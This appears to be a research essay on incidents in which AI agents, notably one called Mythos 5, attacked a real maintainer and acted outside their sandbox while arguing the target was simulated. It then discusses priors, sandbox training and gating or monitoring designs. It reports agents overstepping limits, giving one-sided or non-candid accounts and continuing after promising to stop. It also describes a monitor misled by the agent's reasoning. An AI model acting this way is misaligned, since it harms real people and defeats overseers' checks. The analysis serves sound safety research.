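A good deal of evidence from Anthropic's cases suggests that the models honestly mistook real systems for simulated ones. The prompts told them that they were in a simulation without internet, and hacking exercises often include realistic details. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to hide anything. When it inserted an explicit statement that a host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 abandoned its original way of publishing the package in every replay, though in 22% it looked for a simulated way to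 publish it. The research model used roughly 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real. In replays where the instructions allowed it to give up because of a fault in the environment, it always did so within four turns of losing its target.

The case for motivated reasoning rests on several findings, which are not equally strong.

Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident, in isolation, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model in the original run had described only about 1% that way. Part of this difference is to be expected, because the copies did not see the surrounding context, including the prompt's false claim about the internet. In the original run, the model's reasoning also often did not address whether the system was real.

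**One-sided arguments.** Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave about whether the maintainer was real. All 15 were arguments that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, for example, Mythos 5 cited a file showing that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers do. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was part of the exercise. Some one-sidedness is expected, because the maintainer was real and arguments for that conclusion were therefore more likely to be valid. A more telling result is that Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable models from the same company.

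Anthropic replayed the episode with added signs that the setting was real, placed just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. The share of replays in which the model said that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs. If the model had attacked because it believed the target was simulated, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks.

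Mythos 5's beliefs about whether its actions might affect real systems became less accurate as it went on. When Anthropic asked about this at different points, up to 88% of answers acknowledged the possibility around the time Mythos 5 chose its plan, but almost none did by the time it published the package. In AISI's simulated continuations, Mythos 5 also said more often over time that the maintainer was simulated. A model that judged only the tool results found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, no evidence in six and evidence for a link in one.

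Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question included a promise that no operator would read the reply, and in 13% when it did not. This suggests that some answers were not fully candid, though Anthropic calls the effect small. Anthropic's analyses of the model's internal activity also suggest this, but they are too uncertain to add much evidence.

This behavior may arise partly because models tend to continue what they have been doing. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, and in 40% when three of the model's own turns came after it. A model with this tendency would produce reasons to match its actions without being deliberately dishonest, and Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

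Mythos 5's error is therefore better described as motivated reasoning than as an honest mistake, in the sense that the task shaped its conclusion. The evidence on the research model is mixed. It took the question seriously and later admitted its bias when asked, but it counted only 31% of its observations as signs that the system was real, while a copy that saw the same observations one at a time counted 66%.

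### How much evidence a strong prior can absorb

An honest model can also be wrong for a long time if it starts out nearly certain. Suppose that a model gives a probability of 0.999 to being in a simulation. It then sees something that is 100 times likelier if the system is real. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{real} \mid \text{evidence})}{P(\text{simulated} \mid \text{evidence})} = \frac{0.001}{0.999} \times 100 \approx 0.10,$$

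which corresponds to a probability of about 9% that the system is real. The evidence was strong and the model updated correctly, but it still thinks that it is ten times likelier to be in a simulation.

A second, independent piece of equally strong evidence would raise the probability to 91%. But real clues are rarely independent. A replica good enough to imitate one website's security certificate can probably imitate another's, so the second certificate adds little. This problem arose when the research model decided that it was inside a copy of the entire internet, because almost nothing it could observe would count against a copy that good.

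A strong prior cannot explain everything Mythos 5 did. If evidence favours "real", a correct update raises the probability of "real", however small it was before, but in Mythos 5's case that probability fell over the course of the run.

The prior also doesn't settle whether to act. Let $B$ be the benefit of carrying on if the system is simulated, $H$ the harm if it is real, and $p$ the probability that it is real. Carrying on is worthwhile only if

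$$(1-p)B > pH, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < \frac{B}{B+H}.$$

If harming a stranger is 100 times as bad as failing the exercise, the model should stop when it thinks the chance that the system is real is above about 1%. The model in the example could reasonably carry on at its initial 0.1%, but it should stop at 9%, even though it still thinks the system is probably simulated.

At one point, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 for the probability that the target was real, and it gave a figure of 5%. When asked why it was proceeding anyway, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less. In cases where it had acknowledged possible harm, it switched to expressing certainty 56% of the time when challenged, and stopped or limited its actions 7% of the time.

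### Whether sandbox training creates such a prior

If 999 of every 1,000 episodes a model learns from take place in sandboxes, the model might learn to start each episode by assuming a 0.999 probability that it is in a sandbox. This would be a serious side effect of the proposal, but it is only a hypothesis so far. Anthropic suggests that its models "may be biased" towards assuming they are in a simulation because many of their training environments are simulated, but it did not test this.

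The available evidence is indirect. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and excused it by saying the environment was simulated. In the affected kinds of task, the rate fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late, so training did not obviously reward the excuse. But these rates cover only misbehavior that the model excused this way, and a model could become more inclined to believe it is in a simulation without misbehaving more often. The two Opus models are mild evidence against the hypothesis, since neither relied on the idea of a simulation in its incident, so simulated training evidently doesn't always produce the mistake.

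Developers could test the hypothesis by taking sessions from real use and asking a model, before and after sandbox training, how likely each session is to be simulated. They would also check whether its predictions of harm had changed. If the model gave higher probabilities of simulation after training, they could repeat the training with some real histories mixed in and see whether the increase disappeared.

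Developers would almost certainly cause trouble if they asked in every sandbox whether an action will affect anyone real. The correct answer would always be no, and training would teach the model to give that answer. It is safer to ask which files, jobs and people the action affects, and to treat everyone in the sandbox as real when judging the answer. The action changes the system's state in the same way whether or not the model thinks the server is a copy.

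A model's prior matters more when the sandbox is realistic. If the sandbox and the real server look alike, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so a model that starts with a 0.999 probability of being in a sandbox will keep roughly that estimate on the real server. Developers have deliberately removed the clues that would distinguish the two, so the model has to take the same care in both.

Some evidence suggests that training can encourage this care. Anthropic trained a version of Mythos 5 on additional tasks meant to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that reward the model for accepting failure. A grader scored the model's reasoning for bias on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. This version averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model and 5.2 for the partly trained model that both started from. The scores come from 12 simulated scenarios, so they don't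 show how the model would behave on real systems.

### A correct answer has to control the action

In AISI's experiment, Mythos 5 could predict that an attack would harm a real person, yet a copy of it in the same situation would attack anyway. An overseer therefore can't assume that a model able to predict such harm will avoid causing it. The copy that attacked never saw the other copy's answer, so one might hope that asking the agent about the harm in its own conversation would help.

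When asked whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real, Anthropic's research model said no in 225 of 300 responses. In 210 of those 225, it continued anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do. This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because the model had promised to stop if the target was real, but it also decided for itself whether the target was real.

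A gate can remove that discretion, because a program outside the model reads the prediction and blocks the action. AISI's result is partly encouraging for the proposal, because most of the models had the right prediction available while they were attacking, and a gate could have used it. But the system would have had to prompt the models for that prediction. Without prompting, they considered harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked.

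It is also better for the gate to query a fresh copy of the model than one that has spent hours on the task. If a gate had asked Mythos 5 about harm just before it published the package, the answer would almost certainly have been reassuring. The fresh copy should probably not see the agent's reasoning either. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed.

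Hiding the reasoning can also make the monitor miss harm. The same monitor caught the research model only because that model had written about the harm it was causing. Developers could run one check with the reasoning and one without, and block the action if either predicts harm, though this would produce more false alarms.

A safeguard that blocks an action must also block similar attempts that follow. Anthropic tested a classifier that judges each action proposed in its coding agent, and found that the classifier would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the research model's. In a few replays, Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying something similar, which the classifier also blocked.

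On the disk-space server, a gate could query a fresh copy of the model for which jobs read from the cache and who owns them. If the answer includes the second team, the gate would block the deletion until that team agrees, even if the agent has concluded that the team doesn't exist.
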